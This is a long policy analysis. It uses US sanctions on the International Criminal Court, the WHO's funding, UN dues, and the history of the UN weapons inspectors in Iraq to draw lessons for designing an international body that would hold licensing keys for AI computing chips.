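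Trump signed a second order on 6 February 2025, eleven weeks after the Court issued arrest warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The order, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (Trump, 2025), names only Karim Khan, the prosecutor at the time. But it lets the Secretary of State add any foreigner who has "directly engaged" in an ICC effort to investigate or prosecute Americans, or citizens of certain US allies, without their country's consent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had added twelve more Court officials by August 2026.

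| Date | Officials | Decision or role behind the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, prosecutor | Sought the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant |
| June 2025 | Judges Bossa and Ibáñez Carranza | Allowed the Afghan investigation |
| June 2025 | Judges Alapini-Gansou and Hohler | Took part in the proceedings on the Israeli warrants |
| August 2025 | Judge Prost | Allowed the Afghan investigation |
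| August 2025 | Judge Guillou; deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan and Niang | Approved or supported the Israeli warrants |
| December 2025 | Judges Lordkipanidze and Damdin | Voted against an Israeli appeal |
| August 2026 | Judge Akane, the Court's president; trial lawyer Seye | Efforts to prosecute officials whose governments had not consented |

Sanctions were most clearly linked to a vote in December 2025. The judges rejected Israel's appeal on the 15th, and three days later Rubio sanctioned two of them for "voting with the majority", according to Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025). When he sanctioned Tomoko Akane and Abdoulaye Seye, he gave a vaguer reason and did not mention a particular ruling. Axadle's *US Announces Sanctions Against International Criminal Court President and Lawyer* notes that Seye had worked on the team that sought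 Netanyahu's warrant and was a candidate for election as a judge.

On 9 October 2026 Rubio put the Court itself on the sanctions list. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," he said, according to CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"*. The US Treasury issued four licences that reduced the immediate effect. The most important allows payments that keep the Court running, such as salaries, rent and member states' contributions, until 7 April 2027. Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) lists the details.

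The licence is also a means of pressure. A State Department text in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) says the 180 days give member states time to make progress on American concerns, and that Washington can adjust the licence depending on the results. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum. The Court now depends on a temporary licence from a hostile government, much as the owner of a large cluster would depend on an AI keyholder.

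### Jurisdiction over countries that never joined

The United States objects that a treaty cannot give a court power over citizens of a country that has not joined it. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member, and Trump's order says the Court must respect their decision to keep their personnel outside its jurisdiction.

The Court bases its answer on territory. Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, it can try nationals of member states for crimes committed anywhere, and people of any nationality for crimes committed in a member state. Afghanistan is a member, and Palestine joined in 2015. The European Union also stresses that the Court acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*.

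For ordinary soldiers and officials, the Court has the better argument. Countries routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their territory without asking the suspects' governments, and the Rome Statute lets members share that power with an international court. Sitting leaders are a harder case, because one country's courts normally cannot try another country's serving prime minister. The Court's appeals judges ruled in 2019 that this immunity does not apply before an international court, but some member governments doubt it. Diplomats told Reuters that members could clarify the point, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*.

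An AI keyholder could face the same dispute if the United States had not joined the treaty and an American company trained a model in a data centre in a member state. The host state would have agreed to the keyholder's rules, but the United States would not have.

### How a sanction reaches a judge in The Hague

Trump's order freezes any property of a listed person that is in the United States or under the control of an American. It also forbids Americans to provide the person with money, goods or services. Americans here include companies and their foreign branches and subsidiaries, so moving an account from a company's New York office to its European one does not avoid these restrictions. Deliberate violations of the underlying law can bring up to twenty years in prison.

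The order doesn't bind a purely European bank in the same way, but Rubio can also sanction anyone who helps a listed person. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that banks outside the United States also fear losing access to the American banking system. Closing one judge's account costs a bank almost nothing by comparison, so many banks will do it without an order.

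Officials get no warning because, according to the order, prior notice would give them time to move their money. The order also bars their spouses and children from the United States. The White House's public summary mentions financial sanctions on family members too, but the order freezes only the assets of people on the list.

Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. "Your whole world is restricted," she said in AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). She and two colleagues later sued, and JNS's *International Criminal Court judges sue Trump admin in NY court over sanctions* summarizes further effects described in their lawsuit. When Prost travels outside Canada and the European Union, she can pay only in cash, and she has trouble booking a hotel or calling a taxi. Solomy Balungi Bossa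 of Uganda lost her personal Google email account. Reine Alapini-Gansou of Benin can no longer use a credit card from a French bank.

It is disputed who disconnected Khan's email. According to an AP report in Newsday, Microsoft cancelled his Court address. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the Court's sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Khan lost the service in both accounts. Microsoft's statement does not specify whether the company or the Court disconnected him, but the Court would have had little choice if the alternative was risking its whole contract.

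The officials' legal status did not protect them from the sanctions. International officials usually have functional immunity, which shields them from legal proceedings over what they do in their jobs. The Rome Statute gives this immunity to the Court's judges and prosecutors and preserves it for their official acts after they leave office. But only governments that have accepted these rules must respect them. Sanctions also require no trial or lawsuit, so there are no proceedings for the immunity to stop.

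### Russia's criminal cases

Russia has used criminal law against some of the same people. In March 2023 the Court issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the removal of Ukrainian children to Russia. Within days Russian investigators opened a case against Khan and three judges, including Akane, alleging that they had knowingly accused an innocent man and prepared an attack on a foreign official under international protection. Russia later put Khan and several judges on its wanted list. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan and eight current and former judges in absentia to prison terms of up to fifteen years.

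The Russian sentences affect daily life in The Hague less than American sanctions do, because few international banks depend on Russia. The main danger for an official is traveling to Russia or to a country that might hand them over. Akane now risks arrest in Russia and financial trouble from American sanctions, over cases against leaders on opposite sides.

The two governments' aims have also moved closer. Human Rights Watch reported that in November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". A panel of states holding AI keys would rely on great powers to restrain one another, but these three shared an interest in weakening the ICC.

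### What the Court and Europe have done

The Court paid staff part of their 2026 salaries early, and Japan, its largest contributor, paid its annual contribution early, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). These early payments would help for some months if payments stopped, but the Court still needs a bank. Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the Court's money, and hope for a solution by mid-February 2027. A central bank would probably be harder to pressure than a commercial one, because cutting it off from the dollar would also damage American finance.

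The Court has also begun replacing Microsoft products with open-source software. Infokava describes the switch as complete, while Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel* (2026) mentions it only for some office computers. An American order to cut off software would now do less damage, but it is hard to know how much less, because one of the four US licences still allows American companies to supply the Court with software and cloud services.

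On 28 September, before the sanctions on the Court itself, member states decided to move their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because officials already under sanctions might not have been able to attend in New York. The move solved that problem for only one meeting.

Lawsuits in the United States have so far helped people who support the Court, but not its judges. On 23 November 2026 Judge Jesse Furman in New York refused to suspend the sanctions on Prost, Bossa and Alapini-Gansou. *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges* (Fredly, 2026) reports that he wrote that Congress had given the president broad emergency powers, and that he dismissed all but one of the judges' claims. The remaining claim is that the government chose its targets arbitrarily. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that Furman ruled in a separate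 case the same day that the constitutional right to free speech protects people and groups who submit evidence to the Court.

By the start of December, the EU had still not used its strongest option, the blocking statute. This 1996 regulation forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with listed foreign sanctions, and lets them claim damages for losses those sanctions cause. The European Commission could add Trump's order to the list without needing approval from governments or the European Parliament, according to Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*. In October a Commission spokesperson said that the statute was "on the table", and in November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort (EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026)). Between those two statements, Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the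 Commission to act before the American licence expires.

The statute has a poor record. In 2018 the EU applied it to American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because their American business was worth more. Social Europe argues that the Court is a more promising case, since a firm that supplies its electricity or catering has much less to lose in the United States than an international bank. This is convincing for local suppliers, but the Court's most urgent problem is with banks, which would still have to decide which government's penalties to fear more. European subsidiaries of American software companies would be in an even worse position, because American law would forbid them to serve the Court and the statute would forbid them to stop because of the sanctions.

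### Did the judges give way?

No published ruling shows that the sanctions changed the Court's decisions. The appeals judges ruled against Israel in December 2025, after the United States had sanctioned six judges. When Akane presented the Court's annual report to the UN in November 2026, the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant were still outstanding, according to Yeni Safak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. The warrant for Putin also remained in force.

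Decisions not to act are much harder to judge. In September 2021 Khan announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State in Afghanistan and give lower priority to American forces, citing limited resources. Critics suspected that he wanted to avoid another fight with the United States. But Biden had lifted the first sanctions five months earlier, and a prosecutor with limited resources does have to choose among cases. If fear of sanctions has since stopped anyone from requesting a warrant, there may be no record of it. Khan also went on leave in May 2025 during an inquiry into allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies, so sanctions are not the only possible cause of any slowdown in his office.

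There is better evidence that the sanctions have hurt the Court's other work. A project to give victims medical care fell more than a year behind because a partner organization withdrew over the sanctions, according to AP's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that groups may stop providing evidence for fear of retaliation. Losing that evidence could change the Court's decisions even if every judge resisted the pressure.

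The member states have shown more signs of giving way than the judges. Seven announced within a year that they would leave, and Chad cited the United States. Diplomats from countries that want to stay have circulated ideas for limiting jurisdiction and exempting sitting heads of state, and one proposal would exempt soldiers on international missions. Two-thirds of the members would have to approve any change to the Rome Statute, a long ratification would follow, and the first vote would be no earlier than December 2027. Still, a government that cannot intimidate the officials who apply the criteria may be able to get the member states to change those criteria.

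### Choosing and protecting signers

An AI keyholder would gain little protection by choosing signers from countries friendly to its likely opponents. The thirteen officials on the American list include citizens of Canada, France, Britain and Japan, all close US allies. Japan called the sanctions on Akane "very unfortunate".

American signers would be vulnerable if the United States listed the organization itself. Trump's order lets Rubio add only foreigners to the list, so an American judge could not have been listed personally. But once an organization is listed, American citizens and permanent residents may not provide services to it without a licence. If approvals required four of five signatures and two signers were American, listing the organization would block every approval, because only three signers could still sign without a licence.

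Signers' families are harder to protect than the signers themselves. A keyholder can choose signers who own no property in the United States, but it cannot reasonably ask their children never to study or work there. It can prepare signers' finances before a crisis by paying salaries in several currencies, holding accounts at more than one central bank and setting aside a year's pay. The Court is arranging many of these measures under a deadline.

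Signers need very little from outside suppliers to use their keys. They can keep a key on a small device in a safe and sign with no internet connection. But applicants have to send in requests, and inspectors need somewhere to store their findings. If the requests and findings both depend on one American cloud company, a US government order could halt approvals even though the signers still have their keys. The keyholder should therefore own a basic system for requests and records, even if its staff use commercial software for everything else.

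Rubio could single out judges for their votes because the Court reveals how they voted. The EU's Court of Justice keeps its judges' votes secret, and an organization that holds keys for AI compute could do the same. Some kinds of threshold signature make this easier because the finished signature doesn't show which signers took part. Keeping the signers' names secret as well would be a mistake, because intelligence services would probably discover them, while the public could not tell whether a secret signer had taken a bribe. Hiding the votes also has a drawback, since an angry government might punish all the signers instead of a few.

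Quick replacement would keep approvals going if a signer resigned under pressure. It would not help the person who resigned, because sanctions can outlast the job, as Khan's did. The keyholder should promise to provide banking, insurance and legal help for as long as the sanctions last. Without that promise, many good candidates would refuse the post, and some who took it would avoid decisions that might get them sanctioned.

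Listing the organization would be the most serious step, because Trump's order also forbids Americans to receive services from anyone on the list. A signed operating licence for a chip would probably count as a service. American AI companies would then need their own government's permission to ask the keyholder for approval, and without that permission their chips would eventually stop working. The US government probably would not allow that. It could exempt the companies, or tell Nvidia to install a different public key and describe the change as complying with sanctions.

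## How the World Health Organization is paid for

Membership fees, called assessed contributions, supply only about a fifth of the money for the regular work of the World Health Organization (WHO). Each member state owes an amount set by an agreed scale, based mainly on the size of its economy. Most of the rest is voluntary, and much of it is earmarked, meaning that the WHO may spend it only on a purpose the donor has chosen. A government that earmarks money can shape the organization's work without winning a vote or threatening an official. It can also stop paying, as the United States did in 2025.

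### Dues, gifts and conditions

WHO's members approved a budget of $6.83 billion for 2024 and 2025. Almost $5 billion of this was the base budget for regular programmes, and the rest was for polio, emergencies and a few special programmes. According to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), dues made up 19 per cent of the money for the base budget, overhead charges on donors' projects 14 per cent, and gifts without conditions 9 per cent. The staff could spend this combined 42 per cent where they saw the greatest need, while donors had tied the other 58 per cent to a theme or a specific project. The flexible money still depended partly on the tied money, because overhead charges shrink when donors cancel projects.

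Ten contributors provided 60 per cent of the money for the base budget. The United States had traditionally been the largest contributor, providing about 18 per cent of the WHO's overall funding, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*. Germany and the Gates Foundation, a private American charity, have also been among the biggest donors.

To address this, governments had already agreed in May 2022 to raise dues gradually to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest (PAHO, *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*, 2022), up from 16 per cent in 2020–21. Think Global Health points out that the target is half of the core budget approved in 2022, so dues could reach it and still cover less than half of a larger budget later. Members raised dues by 20 per cent for 2024–25 and by another 20 per cent for 2026–27.

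### How a programme lost half its money without a vote

All the members vote on the budget at the World Health Assembly. In 2023 they approved the sums in the second column below, and by March 2025 the WHO had received or expected the sums in the third.

| Programme | Approved | Received or expected | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to essential health services | $1,535 million | $1,706 million | 111% |
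| Preparing countries for health emergencies | $405 million | $202 million | 50% |

The first programme had $171 million more than its budget, and the second had $202 million less. Moving the surplus would have covered about 85 per cent of the shortfall, but the WHO cannot transfer earmarked money to another programme.

The staff divided the flexible money almost exactly according to the members' priorities. They gave the first programme 38 per cent of the flexible money for technical work and emergency preparedness 10 per cent, and the two programmes' shares of the approved technical budget were 39 and 10 per cent. The imbalance came from the donors' conditions, not from the staff favouring the first programme. The WHO still had to assign $383 million to particular programmes, which would narrow the gap a little. It could also have moved more flexible money to emergencies, but it needed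 that money to pay salaries.

Each donor may have had a good reason for its choice, since essential health services include a lot of popular work on particular diseases. But together these choices halved a programme for preparing countries for the next emergency, two years after the COVID-19 emergency ended, and no government had to defend that result in the Assembly.

### The American withdrawal

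President Donald Trump gave notice on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and his government declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. The US health department's *Fact Sheet* puts average American payments in recent years at $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions a year.

Much of the damage came before the one-year notice period ended. The United States ended several voluntary agreements immediately, which cost the WHO $259 million it had not yet spent. The WHO also stopped expecting the United States to pay its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. Its base budget was still 96 per cent funded in March 2025, but the WHO forecast that it would be $317 million short for the salaries of existing staff because so much of the remaining money was earmarked for other things. Limits on travel, purchases and hiring saved less than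 half of that.

The WHO then cut its planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) reported that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said in January 2026 that 1,241 posts had gone and that 1,162 staff had left or would leave through retirement or other moves. The WHO had employed about 9,400 people a year earlier, so it was losing roughly a quarter of its staff.

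Higher dues and new pledges replaced only part of the American money. The United States had been paying almost $1.4 billion every two years, though some of that went to polio and emergencies. The second rise in dues was worth about $180 million over two years, and governments pledged another $170 million for 2025 to 2028, according to Chakamba (2025), in *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*. The Express Tribune's *WHO receives over $170m in pledges by donor countries* (2025) lists China, Qatar, Switzerland and Sweden among the countries that pledged. By May 2026 the WHO had raised most of what it needed for the smaller budget, Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute said in Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises*.

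China became the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025, China pledged $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later there was no public record of a payment, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* ("US exit sets off WHO budget collapse; Beijing's $500 million may be an empty promise"). China may have made payments that were not made public.

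The United States still owed its 2024 and 2025 dues in May 2026. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it met its financial obligations for that year. The State Department denies that the law requires payment before withdrawal. Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer at Georgetown University, called the withdrawal a clear violation of American law but expected Trump to get away with it. The WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal by May 2026, and diplomats told reporters that most members preferred to leave the matter vague.

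Precedent suggests that an absent member would not have to pay much to return. The Soviet Union and six other states stopped taking part in 1949 and 1950, and the Assembly later let them back in for a "token payment", according to TAG24's *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal*.

### The American reasons and the reply

HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) says the country left because the WHO mishandled COVID-19, failed to reform, and could not show that it was independent of improper political influence from member states. HHS also complains that the United States had paid a disproportionate share of the cost for decades. Rubio and Kennedy, in *Termination of US Membership in the World Health Organization*, add that the WHO followed an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests" and obstructed the sharing of information that could have saved lives.

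The WHO called the charge of political bias untrue. It said it had asked China for information as soon as it heard of the first cases, on 31 December 2019, and had quickly shared what it learned. It had declared an emergency when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China. It also denied ever recommending lockdowns or mandates for masks or vaccines, according to UN News' *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in detailed rebuttal* (2026).

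The complaint about cost is weak, because five-sixths of the American money was voluntary and the United States could have cut it without leaving. The complaint about independence is stronger, because a government can put pressure on an inspecting body without giving it any money. China paid far less than the United States, so it did not buy influence with donations, but it controlled access to Wuhan and to the patients there.

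Tedros told the WHO's board in February 2026 that he wanted the organization to be "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", and asked members to keep raising dues. But dues would not have fully protected him, because the United States stopped paying those too.

### Late dues at the United Nations

The UN's regular budget comes almost entirely from assessed contributions, which donors can't earmark. Late payment caused its cash crisis of 2025 and 2026. Members are supposed to pay within about a month of receiving the year's bill, but the United States, which owes 22 per cent, usually pays towards the end of the year or later.

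At the end of 2025, members owed the UN a record $1.57 billion, about two-fifths of that year's budget. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to members that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" and could run out of cash by July. It was still operating that autumn, but for much of the previous year it had left posts empty and held back spending that members had approved.

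A UN rule makes the shortage worse. The UN must credit any unspent part of its budget to members against their future dues. If dues arrive too late to spend, it therefore refunds money that some members never paid.

The penalty for late payment also takes effect slowly. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal two full years of dues. A large payer can stay more than a year behind and keep voting, and the rule does not affect its vote or veto in the Security Council.

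Late dues would be more dangerous for a keyholder than for the WHO. With licences that last eighteen days, a six-month delay in payment would span about ten rounds of renewals. A keyholder without reserves would have to lay off the people who check the requests long before the late-paying member faced any penalty.

### Voluntary money at the IAEA

The IAEA pays for most of its safeguards work from its regular budget, but its large contributors have resisted increases for decades, and new tasks have often depended on donations. Voluntary contributions to its Nuclear Security Fund, set up in 2002, pay for most of its work helping states protect nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. Several governments also run support programmes that give the safeguards department equipment, laboratory help and training. The United States started its programme in 1977.

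The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency many extra tasks, which the Agency expected to cost about €9 million a year. It first asked members to cover this with voluntary contributions. Governments paid because they wanted someone to check that Iran kept to the deal. If they had lost interest, the Agency would have had to take the money from inspections elsewhere or do less in Iran.

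### Research on donors' influence

The political scientist Erin Graham, in *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), traces how UN bodies moved from dues to voluntary contributions and then to earmarked ones. When members pay dues, they decide together how to spend them. An earmarked contribution is closer to a contract between one donor and the secretariat, so the governing board's vote matters less. Graham argues that governments loosened the rules in small steps, often without expecting such a large effect. Her history explains the mechanism well but does not measure how much influence a given sum buys.

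*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid countries received during their occasional two-year terms on the Council with what they received before and after. American aid rose by 59 per cent during a term and UN aid by 8 per cent. The UN increase seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, which runs on voluntary contributions. This suggests that the United States could direct some of the agency's money towards governments whose votes it wanted. But UNICEF's heads had also all been American, so its reliance on voluntary contributions may not be the cause of the increase.

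Earmarking causes problems even when the donor wants nothing improper. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) examined 7,571 projects at the World Bank and five other development organizations. They found that earmarked money made projects less cost-effective and worsened their results, and they attribute this to the extra reporting that donors demand.

None of this research covers officials who approve or refuse individual requests. A donor probably could not openly buy a refusal from a keyholder, but it could offer to pay for twenty more inspectors to work only in China. The gift would look helpful, but it would subject China's data centres to closer checks and longer delays than anyone else's, even though no member had voted for that.

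### What a keyholder would cost

The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, is a useful guide because it is small and sends inspectors around the world. It has recently employed about 500 people and spent about €80 million a year, which comes to roughly €160,000 per employee, including travel, laboratories and buildings.

A keyholder with 200 staff would cost €32 million a year at that rate. The staff might include 80 inspectors, 50 AI specialists, 30 people to handle requests and keys, and 40 for security, law and administration. The specialists could earn far more at AI companies, and paying each an extra €200,000 would add €10 million. Secure computers and equipment for the inspectors might take the total to about €50 million a year.

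This is only a rough estimate. If inspectors had to visit hundreds of data centres regularly, the roughly €150 million a year that the IAEA has spent on safeguards would be a better guide. Even that is a small fraction of the WHO's budget, so several medium-sized countries could replace a missing American contribution.

### Endowment, prepayment, levy or cap

An endowment would give the keyholder the most protection. Spending €50 million a year at a rate of 4 per cent would require a fund of €1.25 billion. The nuclear fuel bank is a modest precedent, since donors paid for it in advance. But a fund that large would be an obvious target for sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court. Members would also lose a legitimate way to discipline a secretariat that did its job badly, and would have to rely on the rules for removing its head.

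Prepayment would be cheaper and leave members more control. Each state could deposit five years of dues before the first keys are issued, about €250 million in total, and then add one year's dues every year. If a state stopped paying, the keyholder would have about five years to find other money, whereas the WHO lost $259 million at once. A state that leaves should forfeit its deposit. The main difficulty is that parliaments usually approve money a year at a time and dislike paying for an organization that hasn't yet done anything.

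Revenue from a levy on chips would grow with the amount of work. If ten million chips needed licences, €5 per chip per year would cover the whole budget, a trivial sum when each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The WHO already has a similar arrangement for influenza, in which companies that use its virus-sharing network to make vaccines, tests and drugs contribute about $28 million a year.

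But a levy would make the AI industry the keyholder's main funder, and the industry would want something in return. American drug companies began paying fees to their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in 1992, and the FDA accepted review deadlines in return. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate rested on few withdrawals, and FDA officials disputed the data. Still, a keyholder would face the same temptation to approve a doubtful request because time was running out.

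If the levy were a fee for each licence, the keyholder would lose income whenever it refused a request. Collecting the levy at the factory would avoid that, but the keyholder would depend on TSMC, the dominant chipmaker, and on Taiwan's government. It would be safer for governments to tax the chips and pay the keyholder fixed dues from their general revenue, so that companies have no fees to negotiate with it.

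A cap on any payer's share would limit the damage from a withdrawal. With a cap of 15 per cent and a budget of €50 million, nobody could pay more than €7.5 million a year, and at least seven payers would be needed. The cap would also weaken threats like the one reported against the OPCW's budget during the campaign to remove Bustani, but it would not stop several allies from withholding their dues together.

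Prepaid dues, with a cap on each state's contribution and a ban on earmarked gifts, would suit a keyholder best. A keyholder's budget is small enough that it could afford to refuse large donations, which the WHO cannot. The cap would have to count every kind of support, including the salaries of experts on loan from governments. Otherwise a state that had reached its limit in cash could contribute more by lending staff.

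## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and the supply of expert staff

Most of the experts who searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons for the UN in the 1990s were on secondment, meaning that their own governments lent them to the UN and paid them. This gave the UN skills it could not have hired quickly, but it also gave American intelligence a way into the inspections. An AI keyholder would face a similar shortage of experts, because many of the people who can judge a large training run work for the companies that would be asking for approval.

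### Borrowed inspectors

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. No international system for inspecting chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles existed at the time, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history written by the staff of UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. UNSCOM therefore recruited mainly from national defence laboratories and from the advisers to the talks on a chemical weapons treaty in Geneva. The recruits' governments kept paying their salaries, and UNSCOM covered their travel and daily expenses.

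UNSCOM spent about $25–30 million a year in cash. Governments also provided staff, aircraft and equipment, which the United Nations valued at roughly twice that amount. In 1998 UNSCOM's New York office had some 20 people on UN contracts and more than 40 on loan.

The borrowed experts accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, according to a review requested by the Security Council (Amorim 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). They also supervised the destruction of 38,537 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements*. In December 1994 UNSCOM told the Council that it suspected Iraq of having had a biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted having had one the following year, and UNSCOM had the main factory, Al-Hakam, destroyed.

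But until 1993 UNSCOM's borrowed experts typically served for between a few months and a year, and most field inspectors went on only one or two missions because their governments decided whether to release them again. UNMOVIC admits that it was also "sometimes difficult to demonstrate objectively" that the experts answered only to the UN.

### Two eavesdropping operations

In January 1999, American officials confirmed one eavesdropping operation. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying* reproduces the Washington Post article that reported their account. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine, had suggested listening to the radio messages of the Iraqi units that hid weapons. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, approved this in 1996. Inspectors carried ordinary radio scanners and recorders into Iraq, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States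 decoded the recordings.

The same Iraqi units protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings contained information that could help overthrow him. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the messages to the National Security Agency, its electronic intelligence service. The United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy what it considered relevant to their work and kept the rest. American officials described the extra information as a bonus from work UNSCOM had asked for, but UNSCOM could not check whether it was receiving everything it needed.

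The second operation remained an allegation. Gellman (1999) reported, citing documents and unnamed officials, that American technicians had hidden antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad. The antennas picked up ordinary army communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. The US government had lent the technicians to UNSCOM, and at least two of them were allegedly CIA employees. Ekeus and his successor, the Australian Richard Butler, were not told. The sources said that the CIA had informed their deputy, Charles Duelfer, who did not return Gellman's calls. Duelfer says in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Sutterlin, 2000) that he was himself on loan from the State Department.

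Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. His objection is a good one, but in January American officials had flatly denied placing agents on UN teams, and in March their spokesmen declined to repeat the denial. The story is believable, but it rests on anonymous sources. A separate claim that UNSCOM's information helped the United States choose bombing targets in December 1998 also rests on anonymous sources.

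The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, though they did not end the inspections. Iraq had already stopped those in August 1998 and the monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December bombing. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the reports may have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, puts more weight on Iraq's refusal to cooperate and the split in the Security Council. Both the reports and these political obstacles mattered, since Russia already wanted to abolish UNSCOM and the reports strengthened its case. What happened in Iraq also makes it harder to dismiss Iran's later complaint that inspection data could guide bombers.

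### UN contracts and one-way intelligence

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. His plan, published by the United Nations (2000), made most staff international civil servants, employed and paid by the UN. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval. Iraqi oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC.

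UNMOVIC also trained a roster of specialists who kept their normal jobs until it called them up on short UN contracts. This solved part of the supply problem, since few good chemists would wait in New York for years in case Iraq let inspectors back in. The roster had 220 people in October 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002).

Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but only through Blix or one small office, and UNMOVIC would give none in return. Its staff could ask questions about a tip and say what kind of information they needed. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment. It had at least two laboratories analyse each sample and gave Iraq a portion to test. UNSCOM had sometimes relied on a single national laboratory and had shared no samples with Iraq.

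Much of UNSCOM's experience was lost in the change to UNMOVIC. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs. Stephane de Messieres, writing for the Washington Institute, reported that some Council members were pressing Blix to keep out experienced arms control specialists to please Iraq. UNMOVIC later wrote that it had needed more people who could recognise parts of old weapons among Iraq's ordinary ones.

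Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had more than 200 people there and 75 professional staff of 30 nationalities in New York. The inspectors carried out about 730 inspections before they left in March 2003, and supervised the destruction of around 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. After the invasion, American searchers found none either, apart from remnants of old weapons.

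The inspections showed that UN employees could do the work, and no spying scandal like UNSCOM's followed. But they were a short test, lasting less than four months, and Saddam Hussein still accused the new inspectors of spying in January 2003. Restricting the flow of intelligence also did not improve its quality. Blix later said that inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites that intelligence services had recommended, and no banned weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

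A keyholder could copy most of this. Governments and companies could tell it about suspicious data centres, but it should not tell them anything about other applicants in return. The keyholder should not let a government supply the people who maintain its monitoring equipment, even if the government offers them for free.

### Seven years and out

UN employees can stay for a whole career, but several technical organizations prevent this. The IAEA's Statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Most of its professional staff start on three-year contracts and leave after about seven years. In 2003, the OPCW's member states adopted a seven-year limit for most of the organization's professional staff.

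The limits are meant to bring in people with recent laboratory and industry experience. They also free posts for other nationalities and stop a small group of officials from running the organization for decades.

If everyone stays exactly seven years and staff numbers are stable, a seventh leave each year and the average employee has three and a half years' experience. At that rate, a keyholder with 80 inspectors would lose 11 or 12 a year. If new inspectors needed eighteen months to learn the job, about 17 of the 80 would still be learning at any time.

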